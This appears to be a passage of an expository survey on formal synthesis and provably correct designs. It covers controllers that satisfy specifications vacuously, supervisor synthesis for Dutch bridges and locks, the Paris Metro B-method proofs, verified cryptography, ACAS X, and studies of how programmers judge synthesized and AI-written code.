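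Specifications of this form are very common. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2012) presents efficient algorithms for a class of them called GR(1), in which the system must do certain things again and again if the environment does certain other things again and again. Many later tools build on GR(1).

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A controller can therefore meet its specification by making one of the assumptions fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises the owners a win provided that none of the players gets injured, and who then injures a player near the end of the match. Their technical example is an arbiter with a single process:

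(□◇r ∧ □(r → ○(¬r W g))) → □(r → ○g)

The two assumptions before the main arrow are that the process makes requests again and again, and that after each request it makes no further request until it gets a grant. (W means "until", but also allows for the grant never coming.) The guarantee is that every request leads to a grant at the next step.

A useless controller that never grants anything satisfies the formula, because the assumptions fail whatever the process does. Once the process has made a request, it can either ask again without having had a grant, which breaks the second assumption, or stop asking, which breaks the first. GR(1) tools interpret such formulas slightly more strictly, which rules out this controller. But if the guarantee is weakened to require only an eventual grant, the controller satisfies the stricter interpretation too.

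Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, got a controller of this kind from an existing tool, slugs. Two robots share a maze of three columns and two rows, and can move between the rows only in the middle column. The controller steers one robot, which must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The engineer assumes that the other robot will keep visiting the other two corners, so it will always leave the middle column eventually. A sensible controller waits for the other robot to pass before going through.

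The controller from slugs instead drives the controlled robot into the lower left corner as soon as the other robot has moved to the upper row, and keeps it there forever. The other robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption fails. If the other robot is slow to set off, the controlled robot parks in the middle column for good. In both cases the controlled robot also stops visiting its own corners, so neither robot does its job. The controller is still provably correct. Majumdar and colleagues write that tools such as slugs regularly produce controllers like this.

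Their remedy is to also require that, at every point, the other robot still has some way to fulfil the assumption. The idea came from supervisory controller synthesis, the method that Eclipse's guide describes. With this condition, their algorithm finds the sensible controller, and in the worst case the computation grows no faster than for ordinary GR(1). The condition has to be part of the algorithm because it concerns what remains possible at each point, while a formula in the usual temporal logic can only describe a single run. An engineer whose tool lacks the feature therefore cannot get the same effect by adding a requirement.

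Assumptions can also fail when the controller has done nothing to cause it. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* imagines a flight control system that has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If a 101st plane arrives, the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied whatever happens next. The controller may then stop serving all the planes, including those it could easily have handled. The paper reviews several ways to make controllers behave better when assumptions fail and finds shortcomings in each. Some tools help engineers look for problems in advance. For example, *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) includes a method for finding the positions from which the system could make certain assumptions fail, which a designer can compare with what she expected.

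### How large the output gets

A synthesis algorithm usually produces a state machine, with numbered states, an output for each, and rules for moving between them. Because the machine may have a huge number of states, many tools store it as a circuit or as a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a large true-or-false formula as a sequence of tests on single variables. Both forms are convenient for computers, but neither is organised around the decisions that a designer would recognise.

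Kress-Gazit and Torfah compare hand-written and synthesized programs for an arbiter, which grants processes access to a shared resource. The hand-written program for two processes is a loop with two "if" statements, one for each process, and a third process adds a third "if". The synthesis tool Acacia+ produces a program with 4 states for two processes and 15 for three. Its program for three processes begins by granting the resource to the second process and keeps doing so while the other two make no requests.

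This comparison may be a little unfair to the tool. The hand-written loop checks for requests one after another, so it could miss a brief request from the second process while serving the first, which the specification does not allow. Some of the extra states may be needed to remember every request, a step a programmer might skip if she knew that real processes keep asking until they get an answer.

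The best-known industrial example is the arbiter for AMBA AHB, ARM's standard for connecting the parts of a chip. Parts called masters start data transfers over a shared set of wires, the bus, and the arbiter decides which master may use it. *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2010) rewrote an earlier specification of the arbiter and ran the same synthesis tool, Anzu, on it. The table gives some of the results. For the earlier specification, the paper used the better of the originally published figure and its own.

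| Masters | Gates, earlier specification | Gates, rewritten specification | Time, earlier | Time, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 982 | 182 | 2 s | 1 s |
| 4 | 6,801 | 776 | 100 s | 9 s |
| 8 | 36,000 | 2,431 | 7,931 s | 146 s |
| 10 | 45,912 | 2,825 | 18,789 s | 630 s |
| 12 | – | 5,178 | – | 992 s |
| 13 | – | 3,712 | – | 1,610 s |
| 16 | – | 6,056 | – | 3,630 s |

Synthesis from the earlier specification failed for more than 10 masters. With the rewritten specification, it succeeded for up to 16, the most that the standard allows, and the circuit for 10 masters was about 16 times smaller. The new version added a signal that shows what kind of transfer is under way, corrected the timing of another signal, and increased the number of assumptions from four to nine. Much of the earlier circuits' size therefore came from how people had written the specification.

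Circuit size also doesn't grow steadily with the number of masters. The arbiter for 13 masters is more than a quarter smaller than the one for 12, despite having more to do. One likely reason is that the strategy often allows several outputs, and Anzu chooses among them to simplify its formulas when it turns the strategy into a circuit. An engineer who asks why the circuit grants the bus to one master before another may find that the order was chosen to simplify a formula.

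These figures compare synthesized arbiters with each other, and Godhal and colleagues give no gate count for a hand-written one. They also synthesized the circuits that connect a master and a slave (a part that responds to transfers) to the bus, which took 157 and 214 gates. They call both very small even compared with manual designs, but give no gate counts for those designs either. The numbers therefore show that synthesized circuits can be needlessly large, but not how much larger they are than what a good engineer would build. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) notes that for earlier AMBA arbiters, both circuit size and synthesis time rose steeply with the number of masters. Even after several optimizations, its own method needed about an hour to synthesize a component with 14 states.

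### Does unreadable output keep engineers away?

Kress-Gazit and Torfah argue that an omission in the specification becomes visible only in the controller. In their account, developers who cannot follow the controller can't find the omission or work out which requirement to change, so they prefer code that they wrote themselves.

The argument about hidden errors is convincing, but reading a controller isn't the only way to find out what it does. Anyone who runs the alternating arbiter for a few steps without requests will notice the unwanted grants, and people will notice on the first day if a robot parks in a passage forever. Simulation helps less with rare situations. The flight control system might pass every test with 50 or 90 planes, and unless someone thought to test it with 101, engineers would need a readable design to find out what it does in that case.

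The claim that unreadable output keeps developers away has much weaker support, and other researchers explain the lack of use differently. Godhal and colleagues blame an early mathematical result about how long synthesis can take in the worst case, which they say made the approach seem hopeless and "discouraged practitioners from attempting to use it". *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (Ye and Ruess, 2024) points instead to the difficulty of describing the environment, which it calls arguably one of the most challenging steps in designing embedded control systems.

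These researchers each attribute the reluctance to the problem they work on. Godhal and colleagues made synthesis faster, Torfah works on making its output understandable, and Ye and Ruess propose a method for finding missing assumptions about the environment. They may all be right, since people tend to work on problems they think matter. But all these explanations come from people who build synthesis tools, not from the engineers said to be reluctant. The Bosch study mentioned earlier did ask practitioners, but about verification results, and someone who struggles to read a verification report won't necessarily object to a synthesized controller.

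Engineers evidently accept unreadable machine output in ordinary chip design, which is some evidence against the simple claim that they reject synthesized controllers for being unreadable. Godhal and colleagues explain that engineers in industry normally describe a circuit in a hardware description language, and a program then turns the description into gates. Those gates are no easier to read than the ones in a synthesized arbiter.

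The difference probably lies in what engineers can read instead of the gates. A hardware description largely determines what the circuit does at each step, so an engineer can look up which master gets priority there. A temporal logic specification may leave this open, and then the engineer can find the answer only in the gates. If this is right, engineers should mind unreadable output much less when the specification determines everything they care about. An experiment could test this by giving engineers the same unreadable arbiter with either the three-formula specification or a complete one, and asking whether they would use it.

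### Simpler controllers and step-by-step explanations

One response is to look for smaller controllers. A method called bounded synthesis looks for a controller with one state, then two, and so on, so the first one it finds has as few states as possible. Kress-Gazit and Torfah report results for one component of the AMBA arbiter. The tool Acacia+ produced a state machine with 14 states and 61 cycles, where a cycle is a path through the states that returns to its starting point. Bounded synthesis produced one with 7 states and 19 cycles. A variant that also limits the number of cycles produced one with 7 states and 7 cycles, which is small enough for an engineer to draw on a sheet of paper.

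The smallest controller that meets a specification may not be the closest to what the engineer wanted. The smallest controllers for the three-formula arbiter have two states, one to grant the resource to each process. They have no state that withholds the resource, so they grant it at every step, even when neither process has requested it. Preferring small designs makes this mistake more likely, although a two-state machine is simple enough for the engineer to notice it.

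Better algorithms can also shrink circuits. In 2016, Bloem and colleagues reported circuits about 100 times smaller than those from a simple tool based on binary decision diagrams (BDDs). Their tool was competitive with a highly optimized BDD-based tool, so much of the difference comes from how basic the simple tool was.

Other researchers have changed the form of the synthesized controller. In 2018, Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues represented synthesized strategies as decision trees, in which a series of yes-or-no tests leads to each output. Kress-Gazit and Torfah judge the result still too complex to explore by hand. They see more promise in diagrams for tools such as Simulink, which many control engineers already use.

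Baumeister and colleagues leave the controller as it is and explain how it came about. Their method starts with a few requirements and a controller that meets them. It then adds another requirement, finds the smallest set of changes that repairs the controller, and justifies the changes with examples of what would otherwise go wrong. In their main example, the method starts from the alternating arbiter and adds the requirement that nobody gets an unrequested grant:

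| What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|
| Nobody asks, but the first process gets a grant in the starting state | Grant nothing in the starting state |
| Nobody asks, but the second process gets a grant at the next step | Stay in the starting state while nobody asks |
| The first process asks, but only the second gets grants | Move to a new state when only the first process asks |
| Both ask at the same time, but only the second gets grants | Move to another new state when both ask |
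| They take turns asking, but only the second gets grants | Go to a new state, not back to the start, if the first process asks while the second is being served |

Some of the later problems result from earlier repairs. For instance, once the starting state grants nothing, no state serves the first process, so the method has to add one. Someone who follows the table learns why the final arbiter needs four states when the alternating one needed two. She also sees the alternating arbiter at the beginning, and might realise then that she had forgotten a requirement.

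Baumeister and colleagues compared their program with BoSy, an ordinary synthesis tool, on 27 tasks. Both solved 20 and timed out after two hours on the other 7, including all four tasks that involved the central arbiter and the locking component of AMBA. Producing explanations made synthesis slower. When the researchers extended another AMBA component from four clients to six, BoSy took about 6 seconds and their program took 16 minutes. The explanation for that component has 22 steps. The researchers measured speed and the number of steps, not whether the explanations help anyone, and an engineer may find 22 small repairs about as hard to understand as the finished controller. The examples also show only why the old version had to change, not why the method made one repair when another of the same size would have worked.

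Ye and Ruess try to keep each requirement recognisable in the controller. Engineers often write requirements in fixed sentence patterns such as "When T, the system shall A until R", and Ye and Ruess's method translates each requirement into a temporal formula. It then uses a few templates to build a small state machine for each formula, and checks that the machines do not conflict. Ye and Ruess say this lets engineers trace the program back to its requirements, which is mandatory under safety standards for software in aircraft, cars and industrial equipment.

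The method was demonstrated on a textbook production cell, in which one robot arm puts pieces of metal into a press and another takes them out. Five requirements in ordinary English became 13 formulas, but no controller could satisfy them all in every environment. The method then worked out which additional assumptions would solve the problem, and adding four of them made the specification realizable. One is that after a new piece arrives, nothing picks it up until the arm that loads the press has reached the conveyor belt.

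This assumption sounds reasonable, but the algorithm proposed it to make the formulas consistent, without any information about the actual machinery. Ye and Ruess discarded another of its proposals as useless. An engineer would have to check each assumption against the real production cell, because the controller's guarantee no longer holds if one of them is false.

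## Which proved, machine-generated designs are in service, and on what terms?

Driverless trains in Paris have relied on proved software since 1998, and several major web browsers run proved code when they set up an encrypted connection. So practitioners do not always reject provably correct designs. Whether these cases show more than that depends on how much of each design a machine chose, what exactly the proofs covered, and what else the users demanded.

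### How a supervisor is computed

The arbiters in the last section came from reactive synthesis, which builds a controller's behaviour from a specification. In supervisory control, the engineer instead models everything the machine could physically do, and the algorithm disables events to remove any behaviour that could violate a requirement. The resulting supervisor can block controllable events, such as a command to start a motor, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a sensor signal.

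In *Supervisor Synthesis*, Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues describe a gate in a waterway lock. The motor that moves the gate is on or off, and a sensor detects whether the water is at the same level on both sides, so there are four states. The engineer requires that the motor start only when the levels are equal. The algorithm then blocks the "switch on" command when the motor is off and the levels differ, and changes nothing else.

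Suppose a slightly stricter requirement, that the motor must never be on while the levels differ. If the motor is running at equal levels, the sensor could report a difference at any moment, and no supervisor can prevent that. The algorithm therefore has to rule out a running motor at equal levels too. It can do so only by never switching the motor on, which makes the lock safe but leaves ships unable to pass through it.

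The algorithm keeps working backwards like this until no uncontrollable event leads to a forbidden state. It also rules out states from which the machine could never return to a normal resting position, which for a bridge means the deck is closed and the barriers are open. The resulting supervisor blocks as little as possible while meeting these conditions.

This makes supervisors easier to accept than the synthesized arbiters in two ways. An arbiter has to choose among many correct behaviours, while a supervisor forbids only what it must and leaves the rest to the human operator. Some choices return when engineers turn the supervisor into code that acts by itself, because the code has to put events in some order, but researchers have identified conditions under which the order doesn't affect the state the machine ends up in. The output is also easier to read. In the Dutch toolkit most of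 these projects used, it consists of the engineer's own models and requirements, plus an extra condition for each command that needs one.

### One night on a Dutch bridge

Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government's infrastructure agency, paid for much of this research and had reason to want better software. Fokkink's *Formal Stuff can be Surprisingly Useful* reproduces a 2019 news report about the bridges and locks on the Afsluitdijk, the long dam across the north of the country. Three years after the agency replaced their controls, software faults had made the new ones unreliable. The agency brought in extra staff and cameras, and expected a lasting repair to take up to two years.

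The best-known trial took place on the Oisterwijksebaan bridge, a rotating bridge over a canal at Tilburg. Its controller reads 51 sensors and drives 39 actuators. Rijkswaterstaat already had 22 safety requirements in ordinary language, for example that the bridge may unlock only when the barriers are closed. The researchers turned these requirements into 48 formal conditions and added 118 more for normal operation.

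Safety standards complicated the next step. The bridge uses a safety PLC, an industrial computer that keeps safety functions in a separate program with its own certified inputs and outputs. The researchers wrote an algorithm that divides a supervisor between the safety program and the regular one, and proved that the division doesn't change the supervisor's behavior. They compared the algorithm's division with one that engineers had made by hand. The two divisions matched on every output, but the engineers had classed four more inputs as safety inputs. The safety program used none of the four, and the engineers agreed that their version should have been different.

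Rijkswaterstaat closed the bridge to traffic for one night while the generated code replaced the original. Professional operators ran the bridge and noticed no difference. The code passed the agency's existing site acceptance tests for the bridge, which check that the controller prevents unsafe actions and carries out required ones. In *Synthesis-Based Engineering of Supervisory Controllers*, Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues cite this as a sign that the method is mature enough for real applications. The trial is good evidence that generated code can meet an owner's usual terms, but one night without traffic gives little evidence of how such code fares over years of use.

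### The missing requirement at the Algera complex

The Algera complex near Rotterdam has a lock with a drawbridge over it. In *Modeling for Supervisor Synthesis*, Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues modelled the complex with 80 actuators, 96 sensors and 63 operator commands, which together allow about 2.3 × 10⁵⁷ states. Synthesis with 491 requirements took about 35 minutes. The engineers' requirements were sufficient except for opening the gates and closing the paddles (the hatches that let water through the gates), where the algorithm had to add conditions.

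This supervisor never controlled the real complex. The researchers ran it in a simulation and put it through the agency's factory acceptance tests for normal operation and emergency stops, but not for broken components. Although it was provably correct, it behaved unsafely and failed one test because the original specification lacked a requirement about the lock gates and the traffic lights for ships. The researchers proposed a new requirement, and Rijkswaterstaat added it to its safety requirements.

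The failed test was useful to the agency for a reason unrelated to generated code, since a contractor working by hand from the same list could have made the same mistake. Goorden, Moormann and colleagues report a similar discovery at a lock in Tilburg in *The Road Ahead for Supervisor Synthesis*. They made a table showing which components share requirements and noticed that one of four similar stop buttons had far fewer links than the others, because somebody had copied a requirement and forgotten to change the button's number.

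### What Rijkswaterstaat adopted

Roos (2025), in *Rijkswaterstaat, TNO-ESI and TUE improve control requirements in tenders*, reported in March 2025 that Rijkswaterstaat was adopting synthesis for renovations of movable bridges and locks. TNO-ESI, the Dutch research institute that worked on the project, announced in *Successful collaboration with RWS* that the agency will use synthesis to improve the requirements it gives to contractors and will include the models in the tender documents. Contractors will still write the control software, and the agency is only exploring whether to generate code.

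According to Fokkink's slides, Rijkswaterstaat uses synthesis to generate controller software automatically in large projects. The announcement is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and quotes the agency's programme manager. If it is right, the agency has adopted the method but not, for now, its main product. The reason may not be distrust, since Rijkswaterstaat leaves software development to the market anyway.

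The decision followed pilots on swing bridges and a lock at Den Oever, at one end of the Afsluitdijk, and a 2024 consultation attended by nineteen companies. The vast majority responded positively to using synthesis to validate requirements, but their answers don't show whether they would install a synthesized controller.

### Pilots in industry

TNO-ESI has also tried synthesis with manufacturers. *Description of pilots for enhancing computer-aided design for low-code development* (Oortwijn and Hendriks, 2023) covers a pilot with Additive Industries, which makes metal 3D printers. The company supplied six requirements, all meant to prevent certain moving parts from ever colliding. The researchers translated part of the company's control models by hand into the synthesis tool's language and examined two requirements closely. In both cases, the tool found behaviour that might break the requirement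 and generated conditions to prevent it.

The company's engineers could not directly confirm that the printers could behave this way. The hand translation might have introduced the problem, and nobody put the new conditions back into the company's models. The engineers still called the method valuable design assistance and wanted to see it applied to other parts of their software. Later that year, Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues, including Oortwijn and Hendriks, wrote in the magazine article that the pilot had led to concrete improvements that made the printers more robust. There may have been further work in between, but the article refers only to the earlier description, which doesn't support the claim.

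The most recent project was smaller. *Proving the power of Synthesis Based Engineering on the TNO-ESI Demo system*, a 2026 student thesis by Bacau, applied synthesis to a model factory built for training. In one demonstration, Bacau specified only that two products should swap places, and the algorithm worked out the moves. This demonstration left more of the design to the machine than the bridge projects did, but no company's production depended on it.

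### The obstacles that proponents name

Reijnen and colleagues blame the small number of industrial applications partly on control engineers' unfamiliarity with automata, the state diagrams that synthesis tools take as input. They also point to a lack of clear guidelines for making the models, and cite earlier work that mentions poor tools and the amount of computation. *Synthesized fault-tolerant supervisory controllers, with an application to a rotating bridge* gives as a main reason that, until recently, the algorithms could not handle problems of industrial size. Size is now less of an obstacle, but Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues (2025) tested the toolkit on 23 models in *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0* and concluded that complex models still need faster synthesis.

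Eclipse's *Challenges in applying synthesis-based engineering* adds the cost of retraining staff and changing how a company works, and recommends adopting the method in steps. A company should first write its requirements as formal models, which programmers still implement by hand. It should then generate code from hand-written controller models, next verify those models formally, and finally use synthesis. Rijkswaterstaat's arrangement resembles the first step, though it already uses synthesis to help check the requirements.

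Nearly all these obstacles arise before engineers have a finished controller to reject. None of the lists includes cases of engineers examining a synthesized supervisor and finding it unreadable or untrustworthy, but the method's developers wrote the lists and may not hear every objection.

### Paris Metro line 14

Paris Métro Line 14 opened in 1998 with trains that can run without drivers. Its safety software sets a point on the track that each train must not pass, and calculates these points so that trains cannot collide. The manufacturer, Matra Transport International, developed this software with the B method for RATP, the Paris transport authority.

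In the B method, engineers begin with an abstract model and the properties it must have. The model might specify only that no two trains may occupy the same stretch of track. They then refine it in steps until it describes the calculation in detail. At each step, a tool generates proof obligations, which must be proved to show that the more detailed model is consistent and still satisfies the previous one. The last version uses only simple constructions, which another tool translates into Ada code.

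*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that the model had 1,150 components and about 115,000 lines, and that all 27,800 proof obligations it produced were proved. The paper gives 150,000 lines of Ada including data, while a 2001 presentation on the website of Atelier B, the tool used for the proofs, gives 86,000 lines of safety code. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, people had to guide the proofs of 8.1 percent of the obligations, or roughly 2,250. This took 7.1 person-months, at about 16 proofs per working day. Writing the models took further time.

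The proofs replaced part of the testing. Software developers normally test small units first, then how the units work together, and finally the functions of the whole. Boulanger and Gallardo report that Matra needed only the function tests.

RATP did not rely on the proofs alone. Its policy was to validate safety software independently of the supplier, using different methods. Its staff returned to the specification documents, examined each function critically, and wrote their own list of properties the software had to satisfy. They built separate models of the safety functions in another notation and used them to predict the correct test results. They ran those tests on the actual equipment, connected to a simulator of its surroundings, and then validated the track and train data separately. These checks might find an error in the original specification, which could pass through every step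 of the B development.

The record since then appears excellent. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* quotes a statement that nobody had noted a single malfunction since the line opened. The developers of the B tool say that no bugs turned up in testing or operation after the proofs were complete. Both claims come from people with an interest in the method, but a serious fault on a busy metro line would be hard to hide. We can't tell from one line how much of the record is due to the proofs and how much to RATP's checks.

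Siemens later used the method for metro lines in other cities, which suggests that the customers were satisfied. However, machines did very little of the design, because engineers chose the algorithms and wrote the successive models, and the tools translated the last one. So a maintainer who wants to know why a train stopped can read a model that a colleague wrote.

### Cryptographic code in browsers, Linux and Python

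To agree on a secret key, two computers calculate with very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. A common choice is p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Ordinary processors work with 64 bits at a time, so programs split each number into pieces, for example five pieces of 51 bits:

x = x₀ + 2⁵¹x₁ + 2¹⁰²x₂ + 2¹⁵³x₃ + 2²⁰⁴x₄

Multiplying two such numbers x and y produces terms such as 2²⁵⁵x₄y₁. Since 2²⁵⁵ leaves remainder 19, the program can replace this term with 19x₄y₁ and add it to the lowest piece. Programmers used to write these steps by hand for each prime and type of processor. Random tests can easily miss a mistake in a rare carry from one piece to the next.

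Andres Erbsen, Jade Philipoom and colleagues automated this work in Fiat-Crypto, which they describe in *Simple High-Level Code for Cryptographic Arithmetic* (2019). They proved general versions of the algorithms correct once, in the proof assistant Coq. Their generator takes a prime and a processor's word size and produces specialized C code, which the proof also covers. The code was about as fast as the best handwritten C. Google put it into BoringSSL, the encryption library in Chrome and Android, where it replaced existing code for two widely used schemes.

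The proof covers the arithmetic on these large numbers. People wrote the surrounding code in BoringSSL, and the trusted base includes the C compiler and the step that prints the result as C text. The generated functions are long sequences of numbered variables and are hard to read, but each begins with a comment that gives the equation it satisfies and the permitted range of its inputs. A maintainer can therefore check how to use a function and what its result should be without reading its body.

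HACL* is a larger library, which Jean-Karim Zinzindohoué, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Jonathan Protzenko and Benjamin Beurdouche presented in 2017. They wrote the algorithms themselves in a language designed for proofs. They proved that the code uses memory safely and computes what the published standard prescribes. They also proved that its branches and memory accesses do not depend on secret values, which guards against a common kind of timing leak. A tool then removes the proofs and translates the rest into C.

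Its developers designed this translation to be predictable and its output to be readable, so the C keeps the structure of the original program. This matters because the maintainers of a C library review and debug C, and most cannot read the proofs. Mozilla began using code from HACL* in Firefox in 2017, and it was faster than the code it replaced.

Linux took code from both projects for the scheme based on the prime above, using the Fiat-Crypto version on 32-bit processors and the HACL* version on most 64-bit ones. Jason Donenfeld, who submitted the code, told the other kernel developers that he had changed the C to suit the kernel and make it less ugly. He said he had tried to preserve what the proofs established, and warned that the code might still look unusual. Strictly speaking, the proofs cover only the code before his edits, a gap he accepted to follow the kernel's conventions.

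Python took longer to adopt verified code. In *15,000 lines of verified cryptography now in Python* (2025), Protzenko recounts that he proposed the change in November 2022, after someone had found a security flaw in Python's existing code for a standard hash function. By April 2025, the verified library HACL* supplied all of Python's default hash functions. To get there, its developers added variants that Python supports, made the code report failure properly when the computer runs out of memory, and fixed problems with compiling it on different systems. A script now fetches new versions automatically.

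Nobody in this account disputed the proofs. It took almost two and a half years to make the proved code do everything the old code did and fit the way the project builds and updates its software, even though Python had just had a security flaw of the kind that proofs prevent. If no developers had been willing to spend that time, it might have looked as if the project had rejected the proved code.

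### Advice to pilots from an optimized table

ACAS X warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored it as a successor to TCAS, whose rules experts had written and revised over decades. A computer chose most of the design of ACAS X. Mykel Kochenderfer, Jessica Holland and James Chryssanthacopoulos explain the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012).

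The developers describe an encounter by a state s, which includes the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, and the time until they come close horizontally. A probabilistic model says how the state may change after each piece of advice a. The developers also assign costs C(s, a), with a very high cost for a near-collision and lower ones for disturbing the pilot or reversing earlier advice. The computer then finds the expected total cost Q of each piece of advice by solving

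Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum over the next pieces of advice a′. The results go into a large table. In flight, the system estimates the current state, looks up the costs, and normally gives the advice with the lowest cost.

This calculation makes the advice optimal, or nearly so, for the chosen model and penalties, but it does not prove that the aircraft will stay apart. The optimal advice may allow a small risk of collision to avoid many unnecessary alerts, and the model of how pilots respond may be wrong.

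In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved in which positions a given piece of advice keeps the aircraft apart, assuming among other things that the pilot follows it and the other aircraft flies straight on. A theorem prover checked the result. Their theorem is about the geometry of encounters, but they also used it to test a version of the actual table and found cases where the table disagreed with it. Other researchers have verified properties of neural networks that imitate a related table for drones, but those networks were research prototypes.

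The case for ACAS X rested mainly on other evidence. The developers simulated very large numbers of encounters, using models based on radar recordings of real traffic, and compared the results with TCAS's. The FAA also ran test flights. Holland, Kochenderfer and Wesley Olson describe in a 2013 paper how they adjusted the system to be acceptable to pilots and air traffic controllers as well as safe. Pilots who often receive pointless alerts may stop following them, so the developers looked for encounters with unwelcome advice, changed the penalties or the model, and computed a new table.

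In 2018 the American standards body RTCA approved a standard that allows manufacturers to build the version meant for airliners. Experts in a cautious industry thus accepted a table no one could read from end to end, though not necessarily because of a proof.

### Do these cases refute the claim of rejection?

Machines made the fewest design decisions in the cases with the strongest proofs. Engineers wrote the algorithms for line 14 and HACL*, and Fiat-Crypto specializes methods that people had chosen and proved. A supervisor adds only the restrictions needed to meet the requirements. Machines made far more of the decisions in ACAS X, whose developers relied on simulations and flights. These cases are therefore good evidence that practitioners accept proofs, but weaker evidence that they accept proved designs in which a machine made the choices.

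Users could also check the results against standards they already had, so they didn't have to rely on the proof alone. Rijkswaterstaat had its acceptance tests, cryptographers had published standards and known answers, and aviation experts had TCAS for comparison. In several cases the older software had caused trouble, which gave users a reason to switch despite the effort.

All of these are reported successes, and in most cases the authors had developed the method or the design. A company that tried a synthesized controller and dropped it would probably not publish a paper, so the cases cannot show what share of such designs practitioners accept. To estimate that share, researchers would need to follow every proved design offered to a group of companies or software projects, including those that were never put into service, and record the reason for each decision.

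## How do programmers judge code that a machine wrote?

The experts who put ACAS X and verified cryptography into service could judge them against published standards and years of experience. Most people who receive a program from a machine have much less to judge it by. Researchers have studied how these people decide what to accept, first with small programs synthesized from examples and later with code from language models. Hardly any of this code came with a proof, so the studies are better evidence of attitudes to machine authorship than of attitudes to proofs.

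### Three programs for two examples

In programming by example, a user gives a synthesizer a few inputs with the outputs she wants, and it looks for a program that fits them. Microsoft Excel has had such a feature, Flash Fill, since 2013.

Suppose a user has a column of full names and wants the surnames in the next column. She types "Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace" and "Turing" beside "Alan Turing". At least three simple programs fit both examples:

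| Full name | Take the last word | Take the second word | Take everything after the first space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | Lovelace | Lovelace | Lovelace |
| Alan Turing | Turing | Turing | Turing |
| Mary Ann Evans | Evans | Ann | Ann Evans |
| Vincent van Gogh | Gogh | van | van Gogh |

The user wants "Evans" and "van Gogh", so none of the three is right for the whole column. If she adds "Evans" as a third example, only "take the last word" still fits, but it gets "van Gogh" wrong.

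A program p is consistent with the examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) if p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. The synthesizer can easily prove this by running p on each example, but the proof doesn't cover other inputs. When many programs are consistent, the synthesizer usually ranks them by a guess about what people tend to want, often with simpler programs first, and returns the top one.

A Flash Fill user can check every result herself when there are 20 names, but with 20,000 she has to trust the program or understand it. She can't read the program, because Flash Fill only fills in the results.

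### Helping users find the right program

In *Why Programming-By-Demonstration Systems Fail* (2009), Tessa Lau of IBM asked why systems that learn from examples or demonstrations had produced many research papers but were not widely used. She drew on three systems she had worked on, which learned text edits, technical support procedures and tasks on websites. She blamed usability above all. She advised that a system should notice when it has failed, be easy to correct, and encourage trust by showing users an understandable model of what it has learned. She also warned that people weigh the effort automation saves them against the effort of using it. These lessons come from her experience as a developer, and she did not test them against other explanations.

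Mikaël Mayer and colleagues tested two remedies in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015). One lets users browse the programs that fit their examples and choose among them. The other shows users a row for which two of those programs give different results and asks which result is right. In the column of names, it could ask about Mary Ann Evans.

Participants made significantly fewer errors with either remedy and took no longer. They slightly preferred the questions for confidence in the result. The questions don't require anyone to read a program, which fits Lahiri's point that people can judge concrete examples even if they can't read formal notation. However, the tool can only ask about differences between programs it has considered, so if all of them return "Gogh", it won't ask about van Gogh.

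In *Interpretable Program Synthesis* (2021), Tianyi Zhang and colleagues showed users how a synthesizer searched for a program. Eighteen participants worked on three difficult tasks involving regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. When they could see which candidates the synthesizer had tried and steer it away from unpromising ones, they succeeded significantly more often than with a standard synthesizer. People who enjoy demanding mental work preferred to see the search as a tree, while others preferred a sample of the programs the synthesizer had tried.

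These studies support Lau's view that people do better when they can see what a synthesizer is doing. But they measured success on assigned tasks, so they don't show that opacity had kept people from using such systems.

### What reviewers ask of AI-written changes

Language models also work from incomplete instructions, since a request in ordinary words specifies even less than a few examples do. In software projects, a developer often submits the resulting code as a proposed change, called a pull request, and another developer reviews it and decides whether to accept it into the shared code.

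The October 2026 survey by Rahman and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its findings on trust and ownership, asked practitioners in 31 countries how they make this decision. More than three quarters had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each of them answered matching questions about human and AI authors:

| What reviewers reported | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
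| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

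Reviewers said they used tests more for AI-authored changes but were less willing to approve a change because of its tests. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) offers a reason. Developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, so the tool tends to write the tests along with the code, and the tests are then not independent evidence. A proof is better in one respect, because a separate checker has to accept it. But if the AI also wrote the specification, as in Philipp's SPARK study, the specification can contain the same misunderstanding as the code, just as a test can.

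Of the 225 people who answered an open question about what makes AI-authored changes harder to approve, 158 described them as harder. The most common explanation, given by 64 of them, was that the AI lacked the project's context, such as earlier decisions and unwritten constraints. Another 46 wrote about code that looks right but isn't. A proof might reassure those 46, but it would help the 64 only if someone had put the unwritten constraints into the specification.

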